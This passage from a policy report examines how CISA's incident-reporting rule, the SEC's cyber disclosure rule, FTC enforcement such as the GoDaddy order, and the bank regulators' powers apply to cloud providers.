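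Timing is another obstacle, because the other agency must receive the report early enough to pass it on before CISA's own deadline. A 72-hour deadline, such as the Defense Department's for its contractors, leaves no time for that unless the agency forwards reports immediately. FedRAMP's much shorter deadlines for serious incidents would leave plenty of time. But its rules concern federal customers' data, so at best a provider could rely on them for part of its business.

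The exception can excuse a company only from reporting to CISA. A company that reports to CISA must still file any reports other agencies require, because the act leaves those agencies' powers unchanged. CISA must make the reports it receives available to the appropriate agencies within 24 hours. Other agencies would also have to forward theirs to CISA within 24 hours, under a provision that PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681g* reproduces. Without an agreement, a company could therefore have to report one incident to both CISA and another agency, and each agency could end up with both reports.

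### Objections and CISA's replies

Industry's complaints have changed little since 2024. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), another Wiley publication, lists the main ones: the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, do little to align with other rules, and collect too much sensitive information. Speakers at the June town halls repeated them all, according to Fein and colleagues. CISA made few commitments but repeatedly asked for alternative wording, examples and objective criteria.

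Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test. CISA did not agree, and instead asked how it might refine the sector criteria. Dropping the test would make little difference to the largest cloud providers, because they sell to the federal government and would have to report anyway. It would mainly benefit a large private provider with no federal customers, though that company might still have to report under the software criterion. CISA has also not settled whether the rule applies to companies or infrastructure outside the United States.

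Speakers objected that the proposal covers minor incidents on any of a company's systems, even those that have nothing to do with critical infrastructure. CISA could set a numerical threshold in the final rule, because the act sets only a minimum for what counts as a substantial incident and directs CISA to consider how many people an incident affects. When an attack spreads through a cloud provider, a higher threshold would spare CISA thousands of similar reports from lightly affected customers, but CISA hopes to use those reports to learn the scale of the attack.

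CISA has no such freedom over the 72-hour deadline. When speakers complained about how much they would have to submit in that time, CISA replied that companies could report what they knew and send the rest later. It was more open to shortening the list of what reports must contain. Some speakers had warned that collecting details of companies' defenses and unrepaired weaknesses would make CISA's database a target. Fein and colleagues think CISA may require less information for this reason, though they expect the requirements as a whole to stay much the same.

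It is unclear how closely CISA's final rule will align with existing reporting requirements. Speakers asked CISA to use the "substantially similar" exception to align the rule with SEC disclosure and the federal health privacy rules, among others. The 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting its strict reading of the exception, and Fein and colleagues concluded that any improvement could be limited. In late September, however, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Cairncross had more recent knowledge of the draft, but also an interest in presenting it well. No company can use the exception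 until CISA posts an agreement, so the agreements it posts will show whose assessment was right.

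## What do securities law and consumer-protection law require of cloud providers?

The SEC requires companies to publish their incident reports so that investors can judge what an incident means for the business, whereas CISA would keep the reports it receives confidential. The FTC usually gets involved after a breach. It asks whether the company's security was reasonable and its promises were true, and it can put the company under a detailed security order for 20 years.

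### The SEC's 2023 rule

SEC staff had advised listed companies since 2011 that general disclosure rules could require them to reveal cyber incidents. The SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little, and doing so inconsistently. Late disclosure also left shares mispriced, so anyone who knew about an incident early, including the attackers, could profit by trading on it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cyber incident disclosure has two parts. The first covers Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires a company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company, including likely ones.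 If the company doesn't have all this information in time, it must amend the filing later.

The SEC first proposed that companies also say whether data had been stolen and whether they had fixed the problem. It dropped both requirements after companies objected that the details could help attackers. The final rule also lets a company leave out technical information that would impede its response.

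The second part covers the annual report. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, requires a company to describe its processes, "if any", for managing material cyber risks, how its board oversees those risks, and what role management plays. As the words "if any" show, the rule requires a company to describe its security but sets no minimum standard for it. A cloud provider with weak security could comply by describing it accurately, though it might lose customers as a result.

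### What makes an incident material

A fact counts as material when reasonable investors would be substantially likely to give it weight in choosing whether to buy or sell a company's shares. The test comes from Supreme Court cases and applies throughout securities law. Some companies asked the SEC for a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue, but it refused because some harms are hard to quantify. An incident can be material because it damages a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitive position, or because it may lead to lawsuits.

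Whether an incident is material depends on its effect on the company as a whole. An attack that drove away a hundred business customers could ruin a cloud startup but barely show in Amazon's accounts. The largest providers may therefore have to disclose few incidents on financial grounds, even though more people depend on their services. Harm to reputation could still make a small but embarrassing breach material, especially for a provider that sells security as part of its product.

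The SEC's disclosure requirement applies regardless of whose machines held the data. Companies asked the SEC to exempt incidents on suppliers' systems, which the companies do not control. The SEC declined, reasoning that investors would not dismiss a major breach just because the data was in someone else's cloud. Depending on the facts, the provider, the customer, both or neither may have to disclose an incident. The customer can base its disclosure on what it knows, and generally does not have to question its provider beyond their usual channels of communication. How much the customer's investors learn may therefore depend on how much the provider chooses to tell the customer.

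For example, AT&T disclosed in a July 2024 filing that intruders had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers from its workspace on an outside cloud platform. AT&T made the disclosure as the company whose records the intruders had taken.

### Why the deadline runs from a judgment

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period would start when a company reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred. The SEC's four business days start later, when the company decides that the incident is material. The SEC reasoned that a company can rarely decide this on the day it discovers an intrusion. By the time it can, it should already have most of the information the filing requires, because it will have studied the effects on its business.

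To prevent stalling, the rule requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting past the normal time and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time for assessing incidents. A company doesn't need to know the full extent of the damage to decide. If intruders have taken a large amount of particularly important data, it may already know enough.

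Still, the rule sets no maximum number of days for deciding whether an incident is material. The SEC had proposed that companies state when they discovered an incident, but the final version requires only the "material aspects" of its timing. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a company decided promptly.

Microsoft's filing of January 19, 2024 shows how uncertain it can be whether an incident is material. The company reported under Item 1.05 that a state-backed group had broken into some employees' email accounts, including those of senior executives, an intrusion it had detected a week earlier. But it wrote that the incident had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was likely. In March it amended the filing to add that the group had used stolen information to reach some of its source code and internal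 systems.

Microsoft had reported the incident under the item for material incidents without deciding that it was material. Other companies did the same. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then the SEC's head of corporation finance, asked companies to report incidents they had not found to be material under Item 8.01, a voluntary part of the form, so that investors would not take a precautionary report to mean that the company had found the incident material.

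### The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure

Disclosing an incident can be dangerous if, for example, attackers are exploiting a flaw that thousands of other organizations have not yet fixed. A company may delay its filing if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing.

The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs an SEC order. Other agencies, including CISA and the bank regulators, cannot grant a delay but can ask the Attorney General for one, because the SEC wanted a single point of contact.

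A company cannot delay disclosure just because it wants to finish repairs first. Many companies had asked to wait until they had contained an attack, but the SEC thought a filing about business effects would give attackers little to exploit. It accepted that the filing might still alert them. The Justice Department granted AT&T two delays before the company disclosed a theft in July 2024, nearly three months after learning of it.

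### SolarWinds and the SEC's retreat

The SEC's best-known cyber case concerned conduct from before the 2023 rule. On October 30, 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, the software company whose breach had helped bring about CIRCIA, and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It alleged that both had committed fraud by lying about the company's security practices and risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the SEC had never before sued an individual over a cyber incident.

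In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. As Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains, the court found that the company's announcements of the attack were not misleading and many of its earlier public statements were too vague to support a claim. It also rejected the SEC's theory that the law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity. The surviving fraud claims concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds published about its practices.

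The parties reported a settlement in principle on July 2, 2025, but never completed it. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case without obtaining a penalty or any change in the company's conduct. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) notes that the only condition was a waiver of claims against the government over the litigation. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same case again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and cautions against reading it as a general position.

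The unresolved claims about SolarWinds's security statement matter most for cloud providers, because nearly all of them publish a page about their security. The judge assumed the SEC's allegations were true when he let those claims proceed, and no trial tested the allegations. The ruling still suggests that a detailed and false security page can support a fraud claim by investors.

The SEC has since become less aggressive. In October 2024 it had announced penalties against four companies for playing down how the SolarWinds attack affected them, including Mimecast, which sells cloud-based email security. In February 2025 it set up a cyber unit whose priorities include fraudulent disclosure by listed companies, a narrower aim than punishing imperfect disclosure. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* also cites figures from Cornerstone Research,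 a consultancy, showing a sharp fall in SEC enforcement generally.

### Proposals to repeal the rule

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 over the incident-disclosure rule. SEC chairman Paul Atkins later asked the public for ideas on cutting back Regulation S-K (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The associations replied on April 10, asking the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106 (SIFMA, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

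Critics of Item 1.05 argue that it forces companies to disclose incidents too early. According to Free Writings & Perspectives, a securities-law blog, the associations worry that an incomplete early filing invites shareholder lawsuits and gives investors little useful information. The associations argue that without Item 1.05, companies would still disclose material incidents under Item 8.01 and the general rules. But the SEC adopted Item 1.05 because it had found disclosure under the general rules inadequate.

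Attackers have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a lending-software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the attack. MeridianLink had not missed the disclosure deadline, which had not yet taken effect, but the gang clearly expected the complaint to add pressure on the company.

The associations argue that the annual security descriptions required by Item 106 can guide attackers, for example by naming officers whom attackers could impersonate. They also complain that companies' descriptions have become so alike that investors learn little from them. These complaints are in some tension, because attackers also learn little from generic descriptions. The second complaint is more persuasive, since Item 106 is meant to help investors compare companies.

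If the SEC keeps the item, the associations want it to narrow its definition of a cybersecurity incident to match the one bank regulators use. The SEC's definition covers events that merely jeopardize a system or its data. But companies must file a Form 8-K only for material incidents, so a narrower definition would spare them fewer filings than the current wording suggests.

Item 106 also has critics inside the SEC, including Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who would streamline it along with other requirements, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. The SEC's 2026 agenda scheduled an October proposal to "rationalize" disclosure practices, according to LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026). That proposal could include changes to Item 106. The SEC's November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure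 Reform* (2026), would amend several other parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106. For now, the 2023 rule remains in force.

### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

The FTC could challenge a security page like SolarWinds's without showing that investors relied on it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC applies one test for unfairness and another for deception.

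A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone and no breach occurred. For example, a cloud provider that advertises constant monitoring but does none has made a deceptive claim.

The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company promised. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Cloud customers often cannot reasonably avoid the injury because they cannot inspect or repair the provider's machines. This would be harder to show where the customer's own settings caused the breach.

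Neither test mentions passwords, software updates or encryption. The FTC usually argues that a company's security was not "reasonable" for its size and the data it held. This flexible standard can keep up with technology, but a provider cannot be sure in advance how much security is enough and has to infer it from cases brought against other companies.

### The GoDaddy case

GoDaddy, one of the largest web-hosting companies, rents server space to people and businesses that run websites. It had about five million hosting customers when the FTC announced its case against the company in January 2025.

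The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had advertised secure hosting since at least 2015 while neglecting basic precautions. The agency said the company did not keep track of its machines and software, require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), or properly monitor its systems for threats. Intruders broke in repeatedly between 2019 and 2022. They stole customers' confidential information, altered customers' websites, and redirected some visitors to malicious sites. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Enforcement Action Against GoDaddy for Cybersecurity Failures* adds that the breaches exposed login credentials, encryption keys and some credit card information.

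The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* sets out three counts against GoDaddy. The first alleged that its poor security was itself unfair, and the second that it had deceived customers by claiming reasonable security. The third concerned its claim to follow the Privacy Shield principles, a set of commitments for handling personal data from Europe. GoDaddy settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

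The settlement took the form of a consent order, a set of binding commitments that a company accepts to end a case. All five commissioners voted for the proposed order in January 2025, before the change of administration. The FTC approved the final version, with its main demands intact, by three votes to none after President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners. One of the three, Melissa Holyoak, dissented on the Privacy Shield count both times. The FTC announced the final order on May 21, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order with GoDaddy over data security failures* (2025).

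### How the order makes "reasonable" security specific

The FTC's *Decision and Order* for GoDaddy sets specific requirements, many of which address a particular allegation. An order that only required reasonable security would be hard to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's much vaguer order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without stating what the company had to do.

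| Alleged failure | What GoDaddy must do | Time allowed from the order's issue |
|---|---|---|
| Did not keep track of machines and software | Keep a central inventory, with alerts for outdated or vulnerable software | 90 days |
| Did not monitor properly for threats | Use automated tools that analyze events in close to real time | 90 days |
| Managed software updates poorly | Disconnect machines running unsupported software, or protect them temporarily and plan their removal | 180 days |
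| Did not use multi-factor authentication | Require a phishing-resistant form, or an approved equivalent, for staff and contractors, and offer a form to customers | 180 days |
| Did not check whether files had changed | Detect unexpected changes to critical files, or use systems that prevent them | 180 days |
| Left some connections to consumer data insecure | Encrypt, authenticate and monitor these connections | 180 days |

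GoDaddy must also scan its networks for weaknesses every day and hire or assign testers to attack them at least once a year. If it buys another hosting company, it must test that company's security and fix any material risks before connecting the two networks.

Besides these specific duties, the order includes a general duty to identify and control risks. For instance, the FTC had alleged that GoDaddy failed to divide its network into zones to limit how far an intruder could move. None of the listed measures deals with this directly, so GoDaddy must handle it under the general duty and judge for itself what is enough.

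An independent assessor must check the whole program. The first assessment covers 12 months, and later ones cover two years each, for 20 years. An FTC official can reject GoDaddy's choice of assessor, and the assessor may not base any finding mainly on the word of GoDaddy's managers. The assessor also cannot withhold documents from the FTC by claiming legal privilege, whereas CISA's proposed rule would protect the privilege of companies that file reports. A senior executive must certify compliance every year.

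If GoDaddy has to notify any US government body that someone may have obtained consumers' information from its hosting services without permission, it must send the FTC a report within ten days. The report describes the causes, the number of people or businesses affected, and what GoDaddy has done in response. A future notice to CISA under CIRCIA would presumably trigger this requirement, so one incident could lead to two federal reports even though the FTC has no general incident-reporting rule.

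The order does not fine GoDaddy, but each violation of it can bring a penalty of up to $51,744, at the rate the FTC gave in January 2025. Each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. The order lasts 20 years, and any federal lawsuit alleging a violation would generally restart that term.

None of these terms requires GoDaddy to find out who its customers really are. One term bars GoDaddy from using information it collects from customers for multi-factor authentication for any other purpose. GoDaddy must also offer an authentication method that doesn't require a telephone number. A law on customer verification could require it to collect identifying information separately, and the order's security duties would then also cover consumers' identity documents.

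### The Safeguards Rule and suppliers to financial companies

The FTC has detailed security rules for a few industries. The most important for cloud providers is the Safeguards Rule, which covers financial companies that the bank regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. These companies must keep a written security program that includes measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication.

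Under the rule, a mortgage broker must choose suppliers that can protect its customers' information, require them by contract to do so, and periodically reassess them. A cloud provider does not come under the rule merely because it stores the broker's files, but a provider with many such customers could receive separate contract terms and questions from each. The GoDaddy order similarly requires GoDaddy to impose security terms on its own suppliers.

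Since May 2024, companies under the rule have also had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone obtained the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without permission. The broker must file the notice even if the breach happened at its cloud provider, so it has good reason to have its contract require the provider to warn it quickly. Very small firms are exempt from some of the rule's paperwork, but they still have to oversee their suppliers.

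### Limits on the FTC's power

Outside such industries, the FTC has no general data-security rule. It began work on one in 2022 but never issued it. It acts mainly case by case, so a provider it has never investigated has no FTC checklist to follow and no regular audit to pass.

The FTC also cannot ordinarily fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021, in a case involving the payday lender AMG Capital Management, the Supreme Court ended the agency's most common method of recovering money for consumers. The FTC can still seek compensation in some cases, but the process is slower and requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct. For a provider with poor security, the first penalty is therefore often a lengthy order and bad publicity. Some companies may find that cheaper than good security, at least until the order takes effect.

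The act also exempts some businesses, including banks and common carriers. A common carrier offers transport or communication to the public on standard terms, as a telephone company does. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California held that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier services. Under this reading, a telephone company that also rents out servers must comply with Section 5 in its server business.

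Despite these limits, the FTC has kept bringing data-security cases. In December 2025 it announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, which makes student-records software for schools, over a breach that exposed about ten million students' data. Illuminate stored the data with an outside cloud provider, but the FTC pursued Illuminate because the division of security work between the two companies made Illuminate responsible for who could log in.

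### Which providers fall outside each law

| Type of provider | SEC's 2023 rule | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US company | Covered, if the incident is material to the company as a whole | Covered |
| Foreign company with shares listed in the US | Covered, but reports material incidents only when it discloses them elsewhere | Covered if its practices harm US consumers |
| Private company serving individuals or small businesses | Generally outside | Covered |
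| Private company serving only large businesses | Generally outside | Covered in principle, but consumer harm is harder to show |
| Cloud arm of a telephone company | Covered if the parent is listed | Covered, except for common-carrier services |

The FTC can act against a cloud provider even if it sells only to businesses. Blackbaud, a listed company, sells cloud software to charities, schools and other organizations. In 2020, a ransomware gang stole data about millions of their donors and students. The FTC treated these people as the injured consumers and finalized an order against Blackbaud in 2024. The SEC had already obtained a $3 million penalty because Blackbaud misled investors about what the gang had taken.

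Securities and consumer-protection laws are harder to apply to a private company that rents chips to AI developers. It may hold little personal information beyond its customers' account details, and its customers can usually negotiate their own security terms. If intruders stole an unreleased AI model from its machines, the FTC might struggle to show substantial injury to consumers, and the SEC's disclosure rule would not apply to the provider. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips at very large scale, came under the SEC's disclosure rules when it went public in March 2025. Competitors that stay private can run similar data centers without having to disclose security incidents to investors.

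## How do Treasury and the bank regulators reach cloud providers?

Financial regulators reach cloud providers mainly through the banks that hire them, because a company does not need a banking license to store a bank's records or run its mobile app. Treasury coordinates the regulators, but its own cloud work consists of risk reviews and voluntary guidance. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) hold the binding powers. They can examine the services a provider performs for banks, and their rules require the provider to warn those banks of serious disruptions.

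### Why Treasury advises instead of regulating

Each critical infrastructure sector has a federal "sector risk management agency" that helps its companies prepare for attacks and disasters. Treasury is the agency for finance. Its *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024) lists its duties, which include assessing risks, sharing information about threats, supporting the response to incidents and recommending security measures. The list does not include the power to impose those measures. The office that does this work had about 30 full-time staff in October 2024.

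Treasury also chairs the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee, whose 18 member organizations are mostly federal and state regulators. As chair, Treasury can propose a common definition or organize an exercise, but the role does not give it the members' powers. In its 2023 cloud study, Treasury promised to act if it found that critical cloud services lacked adequate security, but only within its existing authority and after consulting other agencies.

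### What the 2023 study found

Treasury prepared the study with a working group drawn from the committee. The group reviewed the regulators' legal powers and spoke to nearly 50 outside organizations, including banks of all sizes, insurers, clearinghouses, cloud providers and think tanks. Participants spoke without attribution, which may have made them franker, but outsiders cannot check what they said. Because the group did not survey a representative sample of firms, the study is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. The study's numbers come from other organizations' surveys. In a 2021 survey by the American Bankers Association, more than 90 percent of banks kept at least some data or operations in the cloud, but only 5 percent described their cloud use as mature.

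The study identified six challenges:

1. Many firms wanted more information from their providers. Some found out how many data centers they depended on only after an incident.
2. Firms were short of staff who understood cloud security, and skills learned on one provider's system did not always carry over to another's.
3. Firms remained exposed to failures that started at the provider.
4. The whole sector relied on a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the worldwide infrastructure market in 2021.
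5. Firms of every size found contracts hard to negotiate. One early adopter was offered terms that would have let the provider end the service without notice.
6. Rules differed so much between countries that some global banks could not use the cloud in the same way everywhere.

Concentration is a problem mainly because banks cannot switch providers quickly. A bank can protect itself against a local failure by running copies of an application in two of its provider's regions, but this doesn't help if a component shared by every region fails. In March 2021, an update to Microsoft's authentication system caused a nearly worldwide outage of its cloud services. A second provider would help in theory, but none of the firms Treasury interviewed could run core operations on several clouds at once, and most plans for leaving a provider assumed it would take months or years.

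Treasury did not conclude that the sector was too concentrated. Large providers can afford better security than most banks, and they can repair a newly discovered flaw for all their customers at once. The damage from an outage depends on what each bank runs in the cloud. Losing video calls for an afternoon does a bank much less harm than being unable to process payments. Treasury could not add up these effects across the sector, because regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service, no agreed measure of concentration, and different powers to collect data.

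To address these gaps, Treasury planned a steering group, more exercises with cloud providers, common definitions, a way to measure concentration across the sector, and incident plans that included providers. It also wanted to encourage better risk management and closer work with foreign regulators.

### The Cloud Executive Steering Group

The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) launched the Cloud Executive Steering Group on May 25, 2023. Agency heads and financial-industry chief executives lead it jointly. It reports to the regulators' committee, to the industry's Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), and to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose senior officials watch for threats to the whole financial system.

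The group's first documents came out on July 17, 2024. One was the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Shared Cloud Lexicon*, a voluntary glossary that Treasury did not intend for interpreting regulations or contracts. It may prevent some misunderstandings between banks and providers. But Treasury had wanted common definitions partly so that regulators could combine their data, and the glossary will make that possible only if regulators choose to adopt it.

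FSSCC's *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024) is a voluntary guide to negotiating cloud contracts. A small bank can use it to learn what to ask for, though the provider can still refuse. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's network for sharing information about threats, published *Principles for Financial Institutions' Security and Resilience in Cloud Service Environments* (2024), which came from a group of financial firms that consulted the major providers.

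According to ExecutiveGov, the project also addressed gaps in coordination between agencies that examine cloud providers and in the assessment of their existing authority.

Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, welcomed the documents for clarifying what providers are responsible for. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, hoped they would level the playing field between financial firms and big cloud companies (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024). Voluntary documents seem unlikely to help small banks much with this, because their main disadvantage is a lack of bargaining power.

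Treasury promised two more pieces of work in 2024, on cloud concentration and on coordinating the response to cloud incidents. Both were unfinished in January 2025, when its *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025) named cloud concentration among the sector's seven top risks. By then Treasury was also using the Steering Group's structure for work on the risks of AI in finance.

### How the Bank Service Company Act works

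Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were beginning to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centers. The act was meant to stop banks from moving work out of their examiners' reach by outsourcing it. If a bank contracts out a covered service, its regulator can regulate and examine that service as if the bank performed it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service, whichever comes first.

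Covered services include calculating interest, preparing statements, and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". This wording fits finished banking software well, but it is less clear how it applies to a rented server on which the bank does its own bookkeeping. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal notes that the agencies have already gained expertise by examining cloud providers.

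The power covers only the services a provider performs for banks. Examiners could review how a provider protects a bank's account records, for example, but the act gives them no authority over the provider's contract to store films for a streaming company. Both services may run on the same equipment, so an examination could lead to improvements that benefit both. But it would not normally give examiners a reason to ask who the provider's other customers are.

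According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Regulation and examination of bank service companies*, a bank service company, meaning one that banks own, is subject to the same enforcement rules as an insured bank. An independent provider such as Amazon is a contractor under the act, so the agencies would probably have a harder time penalizing it than examining it.

The agencies choose which suppliers to examine based on how critical the service is, how many banks use it, and how much risk it carries. Client banks can obtain part of the examination report, which gives a small bank information it could not have negotiated for itself. The public cannot see these reports, so it has little way to judge how closely examiners look at the largest cloud providers.

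Other financial regulators have less power, as Treasury's 2023 study explains:

| Regulator | Firms it supervises | Power to examine their cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC | Banks | Yes, for covered services |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions | No; a temporary power expired in 2001 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Exchanges, brokers, funds and others | Generally no |
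| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks | No |
| Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, under the Dodd-Frank Act | Clearinghouses and similar firms designated as systemically important | Yes, for services integral to the firm's operation |

A regulator without this power can still ask the firms it supervises about their suppliers. A contract may also let it audit the provider, though some regulators told Treasury that such contracts worked less well than a legal power.

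### What banks must ask of their suppliers

A bank remains responsible for work it sends to a cloud provider, so the three banking agencies' information-security standards require it to choose suppliers carefully, bind them by contract to protect customer information, and monitor them where its own risk assessment calls for it. In June 2023, the agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, covering every stage from planning a contract to ending it. The guidance is not legally binding, but examiners use it to judge whether a bank manages its risks soundly, so banks take it seriously.

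This approach works only if the bank can get the terms it needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Service Providers for Banks* describes contracts that did not require the provider to take appropriate measures against risks such as unauthorized access to sensitive customer information. If the other large providers offer similar terms, a bank has to accept the risk or do without the service.

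More specific rules might strengthen American banks' position in negotiations with cloud providers. Some American firms told Treasury that audit rights were harder to obtain in the United States than in Europe, where the European Banking Authority's guidelines require financial institutions to secure them. Providers therefore have to offer audit rights if they want European banks as customers, whereas an American bank has to persuade the provider that its regulator expects them.

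US regulators have begun to pay more attention to this imbalance. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) describes two regulatory actions on September 11, 2026 that could change how banks think about supplier risk, and reports that regulators increasingly recognize that small banks may depend on suppliers they cannot bargain with. New York's financial regulator has also asked firms to identify where several of their critical functions rely on the same provider. Its earlier guidance on suppliers did not include this request, according to Pape's *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (2026). Each firm would learn its own weak points, but someone would still have to combine the firms' answers to see the risk to the sector.

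### The 36-hour rule

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC adopted a joint rule on incident notices in November 2021, and banks and their suppliers have had to comply since May 1, 2022. A bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred. An incident is serious if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to, for instance by leaving customers unable to reach their accounts. The rule also covers incidents that threaten a major line of business or the stability of the financial system.

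Unlike CISA's proposed rule, this one applies to accidents as well as attacks. A failed software update can trigger it if the update stops a bank from processing payments. But the incident must have caused actual harm, so a bank does not have to report an attack it blocked.

A provider has a separate duty to notify each affected bank as soon as possible if it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more. It does not have to notify the regulators. They learn of the incident from the banks, each of which decides whether the effect on its own operations was serious enough to report.

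Banks have asked the regulators for a similar commitment about breaches at the agencies themselves. In July 2026 the regulators said they would tell banks about such breaches within 72 hours, twice as long as banks have to report their own. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that the promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce.

### The AWS outage of December 2021

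In December 2021, several Amazon Web Services (AWS) products failed across a region centered on Northern Virginia. An unexpected fault in Amazon's internal systems congested its network, which caused further failures. Engineers took several hours to find and fix the problem. Amazon then made changes to prevent a repeat and published an account of the outage. The 36-hour rule was not yet in force, but the outage is a useful test case for what regulators could demand if it happened today.

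If a regional bank ran its mobile app and account records in the affected region, Amazon would have to notify the bank once it determined that the disruption was likely to last at least four hours. A general status page would probably not be enough, because the rule requires notice to a contact at each affected bank. If the outage seriously disrupted the bank's operations, the bank would have 36 hours to tell its regulator.

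The regulator could ask the bank why it had no working backup in another region, and criticize the bank's planning if the answer was poor. It could also use the Bank Service Company Act to examine the services Amazon performed for banks, including what went wrong and whether the repairs were adequate. If examiners found a weakness, they could describe it in a report that Amazon's other client banks could read.

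But the regulator could not require Amazon to get its approval before opening or redesigning a region, as banks must for some major changes. The notice rule would not require Amazon to report to the regulator directly. A credit union on the same servers would get no notice under this rule, and its regulator could not examine Amazon at all. CISA would probably receive no report either, because the outage was an accident. Treasury could bring Amazon, the banks and the regulators together to discuss the outage, as it did in April 2022 for an exercise on a hypothetical failure at a major provider.

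### The argument for direct supervision

Supporters of direct supervision want a financial regulator, rather than the banks, to oversee the largest cloud providers. The regulator could set resilience standards, test whether providers met them, and require them to report outages. Direct supervision would also spare hundreds of banks from asking the same company the same questions. Their main argument is that a cloud failure could harm the financial system far more than it costs the provider. Banks cannot easily use contracts to make the provider cover the rest of the harm, and few could move to another provider before an outage was over.

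Other governments have accepted this reasoning. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers. British regulators brought large cloud providers under direct oversight in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). American banks may benefit from these regimes without a change in US law, because a provider that improves its systems for European regulators will often use the same systems elsewhere. Treasury acknowledged this possible benefit but warned that providers could struggle if countries made conflicting demands or required disclosures that created security risks.

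The banking industry replies that US agencies already have the authority they need. The American Bankers Association considers concentration and the difficulty of changing providers real problems, but wants Treasury and the financial regulators to deal with them. It also told the FTC that banks must already have exit strategies for critical suppliers, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Cloud providers told Treasury that repeated physical inspections of data centers add little security and are hard to accommodate when many customers share a building. They could also argue that closer supervision would not prevent the many incidents that customers cause by misconfiguring their services.

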